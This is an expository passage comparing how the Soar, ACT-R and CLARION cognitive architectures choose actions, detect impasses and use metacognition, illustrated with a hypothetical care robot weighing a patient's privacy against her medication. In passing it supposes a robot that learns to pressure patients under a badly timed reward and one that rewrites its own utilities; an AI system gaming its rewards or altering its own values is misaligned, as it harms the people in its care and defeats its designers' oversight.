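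Huffman and Laird acknowledge that asking at impasses also has a basic limitation, because an agent that performs a task correctly but inefficiently reaches no impasse and so never asks. The instructor also could not interrupt Instructo-Soar to stop a mistake, and the agent could not recover from wrong knowledge or accept an exception to an earlier prohibition. Huffman and Laird mention a newer version with a simple form of interruption and some ability to correct itself.

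In the care-robot case, asking the nurse whether to tell her about the patient's refusal would already reveal it. The robot could instead ask the patient whether it may tell the nurse. If the patient agrees, telling the nurse no longer breaks the patient's confidence, and for a medicine that can wait only thirty minutes the look-ahead would then favour notifying. If the patient objects, each option still breaks one norm, so the robot needs a better way to compare them than counting broken norms.

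## How ACT-R chooses by learned utility, and what stands in for an impasse

When several production rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest learned utility at that moment, however small its lead. ACT-R has no counterpart to Soar's tie impasse, so an ACT-R agent deliberates only if one of its rules makes it do so.

### From buffers to a single rule

ACT-R's modules work in parallel. They include a declarative module for facts, a goal module that tracks the current task, and modules for seeing and moving. Each communicates with the rules through buffers, and the rules respond only to what the buffers contain. The care robot's goal buffer might record that the patient has refused her dose, while its retrieval buffer holds the last fact it recalled about the medicine. Anderson and colleagues compare this restriction to human awareness, since people notice the object they are attending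 to and not everything in view.

Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, rebuilt ACT-R in a logic-programming language and set out its cycle precisely. ACT-R first collects every rule whose conditions match the buffers, then picks one of them, a step called conflict resolution. It selects no other rule until that one has fired. A firing rule can change a buffer, clear it, or send a request to a module, for example to retrieve a fact or move an arm.

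Suppose that after the refusal two rules match, one for leaving and coming back later and one for notifying a nurse. In Soar, a designer could add a separate rule that makes leaving better than notifying, or one that prohibits notifying. ACT-R has no such preferences, so the designer has to write the norm into the conditions of every rule that might notify the nurse, or leave the choice to the utilities. If one of those rules lacks the condition, it could still notify the nurse when the norm forbids it.

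### How a rule gets its utility

An ACT-R model contains special rules that recognise a success or failure and trigger a reward. ACT-R then updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α × (R(n) − U(n−1))

Here U(n−1) is the rule's utility before the update, α is the learning rate, and R(n) is the reward minus the number of seconds between the rule being selected and the reward arriving. With repeated use, the utility approaches the average reward the rule receives. Suppose α is 0.2 and leaving has a utility of 10. If a reward of 14 arrives two seconds after the robot chose to leave, R is 12 and the utility rises to 10.4.

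The deduction for time suits laboratory tasks that last seconds, but it could badly distort what a care robot learns. Suppose the robot leaves, returns an hour later, and receives the reward of 14 only when the patient takes her medicine. R is then 14 − 3,600 = −3,586, and this single successful visit cuts the utility of leaving from 10 to about −709. If the robot instead presses her into taking the dose within five seconds, R is 9. To avoid this, the designer would have to reward the robot earlier or measure time differently.

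The choice of rewards matters as much as their timing. If the robot receives a reward only when the patient takes her medicine, the utility of notifying the nurse will reflect her health but not her privacy.

Earlier versions of ACT-R calculated utility as

U = PG − C

where P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, usually 20 seconds, and C is the expected cost in time. In a talk on this formula, Belavkin (2005) compared a rule that succeeds half the time at a cost of 5 with one that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 10. Their utilities are 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 and 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, so the slower, more reliable rule has the advantage. He also showed that the formula is a form of expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If success is worth S and failure is worth F, the expected utility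 is PS + (1 − P)F, or P(S − F) + F. Setting G = S − F and C = −F gives PG − C.

ACT-R estimated P as the share of successes among a rule's past uses. It started the count with some imaginary successes and failures so that one real experience would not push the estimate to 0 or 1. The older formula made an agent easier to inspect because it kept reliability and time separate. The current formula combines them in one number, so an inspector can't tell from that number whether a rule scores well because it works or because it is quick.

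### Noise and the chance of each choice

ACT-R adds random noise to the utilities at each choice, so the rule with the highest learned utility usually wins but sometimes loses. Nagashima, Morita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture*, give the probability that rule i wins as

exp(U_i / (s√2)) / Σ_j exp(U_j / (s√2))

The sum in the denominator covers all the matching rules, and s controls the amount of noise. If leaving has a utility of 10, notifying the nurse has a utility of 8, and s is 1, the two exponentials are about 1,177 and 286. The probability of leaving is then 1,177 / (1,177 + 286), or about 0.80. In otherwise identical situations, the robot would notify the nurse after roughly one refusal in five, and nothing about the patient would explain why it did so that time.

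The result depends heavily on s. Anderson and colleagues write t for s√2 and typically set t to 0.5, which would raise the probability of leaving to 0.98. The result also depends on the number of options. With s at 1, adding a third rule, which reminds the patient and also has a utility of 8, would reduce the probability of leaving from 0.80 to 0.67, although the robot has learned nothing new about leaving.

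When two rules have equal utility, ACT-R picks one at random, each with a probability of 0.5. Soar would stop and reason about the same choice if no preference, symbolic or numeric, settled it. An ACT-R designer cannot get the same behavior by leaving out the utilities, because every rule has one.

Choosing the action with the highest expected utility does not settle the choice when two actions tie for first place, which Belavkin illustrates with a donkey standing between two equally good haystacks. ACT-R's noise prevents such ties. The resulting random choice is fine for the donkey, which only needs to eat, but much less satisfactory when one option discloses something that the patient may want kept private.

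If a modeller turns the noise off, ACT-R breaks exact ties by the order of the rules in the program. Gall and Frühwirth found that this undocumented behaviour differed between ACT-R 5.0 and 6.0. They also showed how much it can matter, using a model that played rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always chose rock. With the older utility formula, the model played rock first because of the rule order. That game was a draw, and draws did not change any utility, so the model kept playing rock instead of discovering that paper would win.

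### What the human evidence supports

ACT-R's designers include noise because people's choices vary in a similar way. In a 1964 experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, when one lit 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their guesses shifted towards the more frequent button over 48 trials, and Anderson and colleagues reproduced the trend with two competing rules. But noise that helps ACT-R model people can also make its decisions worse. With unlimited practice, their model would choose the more frequent button 86% of the time and be right on about 79% of trials, whereas always choosing that button would be right on 90%.

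In *Control in Act-R and Soar*, Johnson (1997) compared how well the late-1996 versions of the two architectures fitted evidence of this kind. In one set of experiments, how often a person chose each move reflected its expected utility. ACT-R predicted this, while Soar chose randomly only among operators that its rules had marked as indifferent. A modeller could make Soar choose A twice as often as B by proposing two copies of A and one of B and marking all three as indifferent. Johnson objected that this misused a preference meant for equally good options, and that Soar would then never reach a tie. Soar's later numeric preferences properly support probabilistic choice, but they also keep Soar from reaching a tie.

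In another experiment, Lovett and Anderson asked people to build a stick of a given length by adding and subtracting sticks of three other lengths. To make 5 from sticks of 1, 2 and 10, a person can add 2 + 2 + 1 or start with 10 and subtract 2, 2 and 1. People tended to start with the stick closest to the target, here the 2. Independently of distance, they also favoured whichever strategy had worked more often before. ACT-R could explain both effects with two rules that applied only when a move brought the stick closer to the target and two that applied regardless of distance. At the time, Soar kept no record of each operator's success. A modeller could have programmed one, but Johnson thought it unlikely that people deliberately keep such counts.

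Johnson concluded that the evidence on satisficing (taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one) favoured neither architecture. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, an ACT-R model that knew only the legal moves and the goal would quickly make a move, while Soar with its default rules would search ahead until it found a complete solution. People often satisfice, but they often do so by consciously considering several options and then stopping, which neither architecture's conflict resolution directly produced.

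Soar was more flexible than ACT-R. It could respond to any goal in its stack and switch when the situation changed, which helped it model people who alternate between tasks. In ACT-R, only rules that matched the current goal could fire, so switching to another goal also depended on those rules. For the care robot, a rule about the patient's distress might have been unable to interrupt the goal of delivering medicine.

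Both architectures have changed enough that the comparison is now mainly useful as evidence about the two general approaches. ACT-R, for instance, has replaced its goal stack with a goal buffer. Its 1996 version could stop matching once waiting for another rule no longer seemed worthwhile, while the version Gall and Frühwirth describe collects all the matching rules before choosing one. Human data on puzzles and sticks support learned, noisy values as a description of how people make small repeated choices, but they give little reason to think that an artificial agent should make moral choices that way.

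### What can still start deliberation

An ACT-R agent can deliberate by retrieving instructions or past cases and working through them in its buffers. Johnson explains that a model begins an unfamiliar task with general rules for recalling and following instructions. With practice it also acquires specific rules that act directly. The two kinds of rule then compete, so the model sometimes reasons and sometimes acts from habit. If the task changes and the habits no longer work, it returns to reasoning.

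Deliberation is therefore one more action with a utility. Suppose the care robot has a rule for checking the patient's recorded wishes first, with a utility of 9, while leaving has 10 and notifying has 8. With s at 1, the robot checks her wishes after about 28% of refusals. The utility rule also subtracts the time the check takes from the reward. The robot will check less often unless checking raises its rewards by more than that time, even if checking regularly prevents harm that no reward measures.

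A failed memory retrieval is the nearest thing in ACT-R to an impasse. When a rule requests a fact, the declarative module reports whether the retrieval is in progress, has succeeded or has failed, and other rules can test that report. A retrieval succeeds only if the fact's activation, a number reflecting its past use and its relevance to the current situation, is above a threshold. Because activation is noisy, the probability of success is

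1 / (1 + exp(−(A − τ) / s))

where A is the activation, τ is the threshold, and s is the noise in memory, typically about 0.4. The part of A that reflects past use is the logarithm of a sum, in which a use t seconds ago contributes 1/√t at the usual setting. Suppose the robot has used the fact that this medicine can be four hours late just once, an hour ago, and its activation is now 0.69 above the threshold. It will retrieve the fact with a probability of 0.85. Fifteen hours later, if nothing else has changed, the activation will have dropped by 1.39 and the probability will be 0.15.

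Anderson and colleagues describe such a failure in a model of a simplified naval task, in which 16 people learned to identify aircraft on a simulated radar screen. At first the model has not yet learned where "Save" is on the menu, and its attempt to retrieve the location fails after 368 milliseconds. Two rules then retrieve the instructions for finding a menu item, and the model searches the menu from the lower left. Early in training, the keystroke that saves the result comes 1.738 seconds after the previous one. After practice, when the model no longer needs to search, the interval is 0.300 seconds.

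The care robot could respond to a failed retrieval by looking up the medicine's record or asking the patient about her wishes. But the designer has to write both the rule that requests the fact and the rule that responds to the failure. If no rule requests the patient's view on the nurse knowing, there is no retrieval to fail. Whether a retrieval fails also depends on how recently and how often the robot has used the fact, which may have little to do with the fact's importance. The robot would easily retrieve a fact it used often, even if that fact was outdated.

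When no rule matches, ACT-R waits. Gall and Frühwirth explain that a rule can then match only after the contents of the buffers change. The robot would stand by the bed until, say, the patient spoke or a retrieval finished. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* also describes a utility threshold that filters out rules, so an agent could presumably also halt when several rules matched but their utilities were all too low. Soar would create a substate if it had no operator to select, but ACT-R gives the agent nothing to reason about.

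A designer can fill this gap with a catch-all rule that matches almost any situation and starts a search for instructions. If the rule has a utility of 0 and a competing action has a utility of 10, the rule will be chosen less than once in a thousand times at s = 1. When no other rule matches, it will always be chosen, provided its utility is above any threshold that has been set. It therefore replaces Soar's state no-change impasse fairly well, but it does not replace the tie impasse, because it is just as unlikely to be chosen when two actions have utilities of 10 as when only one does.

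The designer can also write rules that detect moral difficulties directly. The robot could record in a buffer which norms each option would break, and a rule could start deliberation whenever every option breaks at least one. This would detect a norm conflict even if one action had a much higher utility than the others. However, the robot must perform the check before it acts, and ACT-R could select a rule that acts instead of the rule that starts the check. A safer design would make a completed check a condition of every rule that could disclose information or press the patient.

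Agents might learn some of these rules for themselves. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, proposes that people learn to monitor and control their own thinking the same way they learn other skills. They begin with explicit instructions, and practice gradually turns these into production rules that work automatically. He applies this theory to attention training and emotion regulation. If it also holds for noticing moral conflicts, an agent could learn through practice when to stop and think, although someone would still have to provide suitable instructions and training cases.

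### Why rules cannot see a close call

ACT-R rules cannot detect that two utilities are nearly equal, because they cannot read utilities. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and its metadata. The data include its goals, facts and perceptions. The metadata are the numbers, such as activations and utilities, that the architecture uses to process the data. Rules can neither test the metadata nor change them directly. An agent can only infer or influence them through its behaviour, for example by timing a retrieval to judge how strong a memory is, or by rehearsing a fact to strengthen it.

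Soar has the same restriction, but its substates let the agent detect when procedural memory has failed to select or apply an operator. ACT-R provides status information for declarative memory, perception and movement, but not for procedural memory. This difference is largely due to how each architecture represents an action. Soar spreads the knowledge about an operator over several rules, so the agent may have some of it and lack the rest. An ACT-R rule contains both the conditions for an action and the action itself, so as long as one rule matches, ACT-R can fire it and there is no failure to report.

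The two designs also serve different purposes. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare the mechanisms of ten architectures by the problem each solves. They describe ACT-R's mechanism as a way to use memory and choose valuable actions under time constraints, and Soar's as a way to recover from a specific failure of control without repeating the same search.

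Laird suggests that future architectures might let rules read metadata but not change it. For instance, a buffer could show the activation of a retrieved fact to indicate how confident the agent should be in it. The agent would then need built-in or learned knowledge to interpret the number. Keeping the ban on changing metadata seems wise for an ethical agent, since a robot that could rewrite its own utilities could make any action look best.

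### The proposal for process-state buffers

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of giving agents more information about their own processing. Metacognition means reasoning about cognition, including one's own. The proposal adds the information needed for this to working memory and uses the ordinary cognitive cycle to reason about it, rather than a separate monitoring subsystem like CLARION's.

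Every module, including procedural memory, would have a process-state buffer. Besides success or failure, the buffer could report confidence, a partial result such as the first letter of an answer, or a feeling of knowing something that the agent cannot recall. A perception module could report surprise. The proposal also adds an episodic memory, so that the agent can review what it did, and a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Soar already has both, but ACT-R has neither built in, so its modellers mark imagined situations by convention, using reserved slots in memory items.

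Laird and colleagues illustrate the proposal with three examples. In one, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe", and the buffer for semantic memory, its store of general facts, shows that the word is uncommon. The agent searches its episodic memory for an earlier game with that answer and finds none, but the buffer shows that the word is very familiar. The agent reasons that an uncommon word that feels familiar was probably a previous answer, so it discards "tripe".

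In the chess example, the agent has run out of memorised opening moves and its procedural memory does not return a single definite action. Soar and a related architecture, Sigma, then compare the moves in a substate, much as Soar does in the eight puzzle. In the remaining example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. Its instructor tells it to improve. The robot recalls the episode, notices that it keeps closing the door only to open it again, and learns to leave it open while items remain.

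The refrigerator robot never reaches an impasse and starts to reflect only because a person criticises it. A care robot that efficiently violates its patients' privacy might likewise need a complaint before it reconsidered. The examples show how the proposed parts could work together, but they are not experiments, and Laird and colleagues do not specify much of the knowledge an agent would need to use the new information well.

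To reproduce an impasse, ACT-R would need more than a buffer that reports when the utilities of leaving and notifying are almost equal. By the time a rule could respond to that report, ACT-R would already have chosen one of them, and the robot might be sending the message to the nurse. A Soar impasse holds back the choice as well as reporting the problem. For ACT-R to do the same, its designers would have to let conflict resolution end without a choice, perhaps whenever the two highest utilities lie within a set margin. That would stop the robot when the utilities were 0.61 and 0.60, whereas Soar's numeric preferences would not stop it there. It would still let the robot notify the nurse without hesitation if it had learned a high utility for doing so from rewards that never accounted for the patient's privacy.

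## How CLARION combines intuition and rules, and when its supervisor intervenes

CLARION uses both its intuition and its explicit rules at every step, so a rule can influence what the agent does even when nothing has failed. Its supervisor, the metacognitive subsystem, monitors the agent's reasoning and can redirect it, for instance when no conclusion is strong enough to act on.

### Two levels in each of four subsystems

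*Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and Mathews, 2005) describes CLARION's four subsystems. The action-centred subsystem chooses actions, such as moving an arm or taking a step of reasoning. The non-action-centred subsystem holds general knowledge and draws inferences from it. The motivational subsystem supplies drives, such as hunger or the urge to obey social norms, and the metacognitive subsystem monitors and adjusts the other three.

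All four subsystems have both an implicit and an explicit level. The individual units in an implicit network generally mean nothing on their own, whereas an explicit rule uses concepts such as "patient" and "refused", which the agent can examine and report. Sun has since argued that language models correspond roughly to human intuition, because they have absorbed patterns from large amounts of text, and that they could work alongside symbolic reasoning in such an architecture.

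### The eight steps of a decision

When the patient refuses her medicine, a care robot built on CLARION would go through eight steps.

1. The robot observes the situation, including the refusal and the late dose.
2. Its network gives each possible action a Q-value, an estimate of how good that action is in this situation. The robot picks one action at random, with better odds for higher values.
3. It finds the rules that match the situation and picks one of the actions they recommend, also at random.
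4. It chooses between the network's candidate and the rules' candidate, or combines the two levels' recommendations.
5. It performs the action and observes the new situation and any reward.
6. It adjusts the network in response to the reward.
7. It creates, refines or deletes rules.
8. It returns to step 1.

For step 2, *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of CLARION project slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, gives the same formula as Soar's "boltzmann" policy, in which an action's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(value / temperature). Suppose the network's values are 0.6 for leaving, 0.5 for notifying the nurse and 0.3 for reminding the patient. At a temperature of 0.1, the three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 20. The chance of becoming the network's candidate is therefore 70.5% for leaving, 26% for notifying and 3.5% for reminding.

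Step 3 uses the same formula, but with the utilities of rules in place of Q-values. A rule's utility is its benefit minus a scaled cost, where the cost is the time the rule takes compared with the average. By default,

benefit = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

Suppose one rule recommends notifying the nurse to protect the patient's health, and it has succeeded nine times without a failure. Its benefit is 10/11, or about 0.91. A new rule recommends leaving to protect the patient's privacy. It hasn't been tried yet, so its benefit is 1/2. If the two rules take equally long, CLARION picks one at random, with odds that favour notifying. No impasse arises, so the robot gets no signal that two of its explicit norms conflict.

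In step 6, the network learns from reward much as Soar does with Sarsa, except that the update uses the value of the best next action instead of the value of the action the agent selects next. Step 7 can turn a successful choice by the network into an explicit rule.

CLARION completes steps 2 and 3 before it chooses between the levels in step 4, so the rules are not a fallback for cases that intuition cannot handle. But a robot that applies the rule "if the patient refuses, leave" uses explicit knowledge without deliberating. To deliberate, the action-centred subsystem has to choose an internal action, such as running a step of inference in the non-action-centred subsystem. In the simulations that follow, it does so when its current goal calls for inference, and the metacognitive subsystem can set that goal.

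### How much a rule can guarantee

In the simplest version of step 4, the robot uses the explicit level's candidate with probability P_TL (for "top level") and the implicit level's candidate with probability P_BL = 1 − P_TL. Suppose P_TL is 0.6 and the only rule that matches recommends leaving, to protect the patient's confidence. The robot still uses its network's candidate 40% of the time, and that candidate is to notify the nurse 26% of the time. It therefore tells the nurse after about 10% of refusals (0.4 × 0.26), even though its only matching rule recommends leaving.

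A designer can prevent this by combining the levels instead of choosing between them. Positive conclusions at the explicit level then add to the network's values, and a negative conclusion vetoes an action. A rule against disclosing the refusal would reduce the 10% to zero, much as a prohibition does in Soar. Wilson and colleagues also describe two ways for one level to correct the other. The explicit level can revise the network's suggestion, which they think happens mostly in reasoning, or the network can take the rules' suggestion into account, which they associate with skilled performance. Either correction could be a weighted sum, which cannot guarantee that a norm will hold.

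P_TL can be fixed or set by "probability matching", which makes each level's chance of control proportional to its past success rate multiplied by a weight. With equal weights, if the network has succeeded 90% of the time and the rules 60%, P_TL is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. P_TL then does not depend on how hard the present case is, but it does depend on what counts as success. If the robot's rewards measure only whether patients take their medicine, a network that has learned to pressure patients will look successful, and the robot will follow its rules less and less.

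### What the supervisor can change

The metacognitive subsystem can set the other subsystems' goals and rewards, filter their inputs, choose their methods of learning and reasoning, and adjust parameters such as learning rates. It can also set the balance between the two levels and interrupt a process. It gets its information from a monitoring buffer, which records how well each subsystem is performing and learning, including the strength of its leading conclusions.

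Wilson, Helie and Sun explain how CLARION sets goals in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*. In the method they prefer, a goal's score is the sum, over all drives, of the drive's strength multiplied by the goal's relevance to that drive. Suppose the robot's drive to nurture has a strength of 0.7 and its drive for honour, meaning obedience to social norms, has a strength of 0.6. The goal of getting the dose taken has a relevance of 0.9 to nurture and 0.1 to honour, so it scores 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Respecting the refusal has relevances of 0.2 and 0.8, so it scores 0.14 + 0.48 = 0.62, which is lower than the score for the dose. The current goal also receives a bonus, to stop the agent switching back and forth. A robot that has just brought the medicine presumably already has the dose as its goal, so the bonus would go to the dose.

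The sum resolves the disagreement between the two drives but leaves no record of it. A conflict can therefore start deliberation only if some other signal reveals it, and CLARION's simulations use three signals that might do so.

### Relative strength and Metcalfe's puzzle solvers

Relative strength is a measure of how far one conclusion stands out from its competitors. If S_i is the strength of conclusion i, its relative strength is

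RS_i = S_i / Σ_j S_j

If three conclusions have strengths of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, their relative strengths are the same numbers, because the strengths add up to 1, and none of the conclusions stands out.

Sun and colleagues used this measure to simulate a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe. She gave 134 students a story containing a puzzle. Every ten seconds, they wrote down how "warm" they felt, from 0 (no idea of the solution) to 10 (certain of it). Forty-three found the right answer and 44 gave a wrong one. The students who were right gave lower last ratings before answering than those who were wrong. The difference was statistically significant for the last rating and for the last two together, but not for the last three (p = 0.09).

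Metcalfe's explanation was that students who thought of several plausible answers had to weigh them against each other, which kept their certainty low but made them more likely to choose the best one. Students who thought of only one answer had nothing to compare it with, so they felt sure of it and were more often wrong.

In the simulation, a rule in the action-centred subsystem performs inference step by step. A second rule outputs a conclusion once the conclusion's relative strength exceeds 0.5. The warmth rating is the relative strength in the monitoring buffer. Simulated solvers that reached the correct answer had an average final rating of 3.327, compared with 5.241 for those that were wrong. The averages for the previous rating were 3.299 and 5.085, respectively.

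The simulation shows that Metcalfe's explanation can account for the pattern, and that CLARION can represent a person's sense of certainty without special machinery for that experiment. Sun and colleagues go too far in taking the result as confirmation of the explanation, because they built in the difference it assumes by giving some simulated solvers few relevant rules and others more.

In this model, the agent starts reasoning because it already has a goal that calls for inference, and relative strength determines when it may stop. A designer could also have low relative strength trigger reasoning, but Metcalfe's results suggest that this would often help the wrong agents. A supervisor that stepped in only when certainty was low would have missed the students who were confidently wrong.

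### The weak conclusion with no competitor

A conclusion with no rivals has a relative strength of 1, whether it is good or bad. For example, if the robot's only conclusion is that the patient would not mind the nurse knowing, and its strength is 0.05, then its relative strength is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1. To catch such a weak conclusion, the agent also has to compare S itself with a fixed threshold.

The second signal comes from another CLARION simulation that uses such a threshold. Wilson and colleagues describe how people draw conclusions from their own ignorance. Asked whether Henry Kissinger was 6 feet 6 inches tall, one person answered that he couldn't be, because anyone that tall would be known for it. In the simulation, the agent starts with ordinary inference. If the monitoring buffer shows uniformly low activation, meaning that no conclusion is strong, the metacognitive subsystem replaces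 the agent's goal with "lack of knowledge" inference. If no conclusion has an activation above 0.1 although many rules point to the one in question, the agent answers "no". If no rules point to it, the agent leaves the question open.

This fully qualifies as a trigger because the supervisor detects a problem during routine reasoning and starts a different kind of reasoning in response. It is CLARION's closest equivalent to the failed retrieval that can start deliberation in ACT-R. The simulation reproduced the pattern of people's answers, but only for a handful of recorded exchanges.

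The inference itself would be dangerous in the care robot. Suppose the robot checks whether the patient objects to the nurse knowing, and no conclusion has an activation above 0.1. If it has many rules about why patients object to disclosures, it will infer that she does not object, because otherwise it would have expected to know. The more it has learned about privacy in general, the more readily it will treat her silence as consent, even though she may never have been asked. For questions about consent, the designer should make the robot ask the patient when activation is low.

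The two thresholds come from separate simulations, but a designer could use both. The table applies them to invented cases. A threshold "holds back" a conclusion that does not exceed it.

| Strengths of the conclusions | Relative strength of the strongest | Threshold that holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 alone | 1.00 | Absolute (0.1) |
| 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.42 | Both |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.50 | Relative (0.5) |
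| 0.61 and 0.60 | 0.504 | Neither |
| 0.90 and ten at 0.10 | 0.47 | Relative (0.5) |
| 0.90 alone | 1.00 | Neither |

With only two conclusions, any lead gives the stronger one a relative strength above 0.5, so the relative threshold accepts 0.61 over 0.60, just as Soar's numeric preferences do. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would fix this by requiring the stronger conclusion to be more than one and a half times as strong as its rival. But relative strength falls as the number of rivals grows. A conclusion nine times as strong as each of ten rivals fails the test. A designer who wants to detect close calls would do better to compare the two strongest conclusions directly.

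Neither threshold helps in the last row, where the robot has generated only one option and has high confidence in it. Soar has the same problem because it selects a lone candidate without reaching an impasse.

### Drive strength and the inverted U

The third signal is the strength of a drive, which shifts control between the two levels. The shift follows an inverted-U curve, so that one level's share of control first rises with the drive and then falls. CLARION's developers have not been consistent about which level the curve describes. In their general account of level selection, Wilson and colleagues write it as

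P_BL = ax² + bx + c

where x is the strength of the drive and a is negative. Taken literally, this makes an agent most intuitive under moderate pressure and increasingly rule-governed as the pressure becomes extreme. The label is almost certainly a slip, because a worked example in the same slides uses the curve for P_TL. So does the published account of that example, Wilson, Sun and Mathews (2010), in *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias*, where the curve is

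P_TL = −0.38x² + 0.2x + 0.58

The curve therefore gives the probability of using the explicit level. That probability is 0.58 when the drive is absent, peaks at about 0.61 when the drive is 0.26, and falls to 0.40 at full strength. Strong pressure therefore weakens control much more than moderate pressure improves it.

The example simulates a 2003 experiment by Lambert and colleagues. Participants saw a face for a fifth of a second, then a picture of a tool or a gun, and had just over half a second to say which it was. Some expected to discuss their answers with the others in the room, which made them more anxious. Those participants made more stereotyped errors, such as mistaking a tool for a gun after seeing a black face. Lambert and colleagues estimated that people controlled their responses 60% of the time in private and 53% when they expected a discussion.

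In the model, the explicit level has rules that identify the objects correctly, while the network has learned a biased association between race and guns. Expecting a discussion strengthens the honour drive. The metacognitive subsystem set the average probability of explicit control to 0.599 in the private group and 0.528 in the group expecting a discussion. After seeing a black face, the simulated participants mistook tools for guns 22.4% of the time in the private group and 27% in the other. The match on control is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve with three adjustable coefficients can easily fit two values. The mechanism is more useful because it shows how pressure can increase prejudiced errors without strengthening the prejudice.

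Copying this mechanism in a care robot would be counterproductive. Once the robot's drive to obey social norms (the honour drive) exceeds a strength of 0.26, any further increase makes the robot less likely to use its explicit rules about those norms. People may well behave this way under pressure, but a designer can choose a curve in which the likelihood of using the rules keeps rising with the drive.

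More explicit control does not always improve performance, though. In *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, Brooks, Wilson and Sun (2012) simulated a task in which people directed aircraft to runways. In the original study, participants given a very demanding target landed fewer aircraft than those told to do their best. Brooks and colleagues modelled the target by raising P_TL from 0.05 to 0.20, and their agents also did worse. The agents' initial rules covered only which moves were available, while the network gradually learned which moves worked well. The researchers set the two probabilities by hand, so the simulation does not test whether drives would produce them. But it suggests that shifting control to the rules helps only if the rules are good. A robot would gain little from consulting its rules more often if they covered only which actions it may take and not when it should take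 them.

Drive strength changes the odds that the robot will use a rule, but unlike the first two signals, it gives no information about the reasoning itself. No particular event marks when the robot starts to think.

### A separate supervisor or a single process

Laird and colleagues call designs like CLARION hierarchical, because special modules sit on top of ordinary cognition and run in parallel with it. Their other example is MIDCA, the "metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture". *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) explains that MIDCA runs a complete metacognitive cycle after each phase of its ordinary cycle. The metacognitive cycle compares a record of the agent's reasoning with expectations, for example that a plan will exist once planning has finished. If they don't match, MIDCA looks for the cause.

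Cox and colleagues demonstrate this with a gardening agent that has to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones, but does not know that its herbicide spreads to neighbouring squares. When a native plant dies, the agent cannot explain the death, and this failure violates an expectation about its own reasoning. Through its metacognitive cycle, the agent concludes that its knowledge of spraying is incomplete and sets a goal to learn more. In two experiments of 2,000 trials each, it achieved more of its goals than a standard planning agent. However, the standard agent could not learn, so the experiments show the value of learning from failure but not whether a separate module is needed, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be.

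MIDCA's trigger also depends on the agent being puzzled. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, it would have blamed him for the death and never examined its own knowledge. A care robot that discloses a refusal and then finds the patient upset could attribute her mood to pain and learn nothing.

Sun and colleagues argue for a separate supervisor because, they say, Soar and ACT-R leave metacognition to ordinary rules, which can capture only a small part of it. An ACT-R model of Metcalfe's task would calculate how strongly each answer competes with the others, but its rules would not have access to the result. Sun and colleagues anticipate the objection that an architecture with fewer special mechanisms gives deeper explanations, and they answer that a simple architecture explains little if it cannot account for most of the phenomena.

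A separate supervisor is attractive for machine ethics mainly because, unlike a Soar impasse, it can reveal a problem while everything appears to be going well. But the supervisor may be hard to inspect. According to Wilson and colleagues, the implicit level of the metacognitive subsystem is usually in control, because people regulate their own thinking quickly and without effort. That level is a neural network, so a hospital that asked why the robot had not stopped to think might not get an explanation it could understand.

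Laird and colleagues defend the single process by arguing that thinking about one's own reasoning differs from other thinking only in its subject. In Soar, the robot can use everything it knows about the patient to judge whether it is treating her properly, and it can learn from that judgment with its usual mechanisms. A separate supervisor would need its own form of that knowledge. Laird and colleagues also restrict all reasoning to the contents of working memory. This prevents the agent from knowing itself completely, but it keeps processing efficient and closer to what neuroscience suggests about human memory.

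The drawback is that monitoring competes with the task for the same process. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that urgency can crowd out reflection during routine work. A separate supervisor does not avoid the problem entirely, since Cox and colleagues warn that reasoning about reasoning can waste resources when time is short.

Experiments have not settled the matter. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep a record of their own processing and found no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing them. Many of the architectures' designers had taken ideas from human psychology instead of building on earlier systems.

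The two sides may also be closer than they seem. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) adds a dedicated module for metacognitive assessment to the Common Model. Laird and colleagues consider such a module compatible with the single process, as long as it delivers its assessments to a buffer in working memory, where ordinary rules can respond to them. A separate module would then do the monitoring, while the reasoning it prompts would draw on all the agent's knowledge. This seems the most promising arrangement for the care robot, because a module could signal that two options are nearly equal, and the robot could use what it knows about the patient to decide between them.

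It would still need a way to hold back the action in the meantime, because CLARION's algorithm goes straight from choosing an action in step 4 to performing it in step 5. As in ACT-R, a designer could block every disclosure until the robot has completed a check, here by having the explicit rules veto it.

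## How a resolved problem becomes a habit

An agent that has reasoned its way through a problem would waste time doing so again whenever the problem recurs. Soar, ACT-R and CLARION can each turn the outcome into a habit, so the agent no longer needs to stop and think. Soar can do this after a single episode, while ACT-R needs repetition. CLARION learns in both directions between intuition and rules.

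### Chunking in Soar

Soar's mechanism is chunking. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented it as a general way to acquire rules from experience of pursuing goals. Whenever reasoning in a substate produces a result, Soar works backwards to find the facts the result depended on, then builds a rule that goes straight from those facts to the result.

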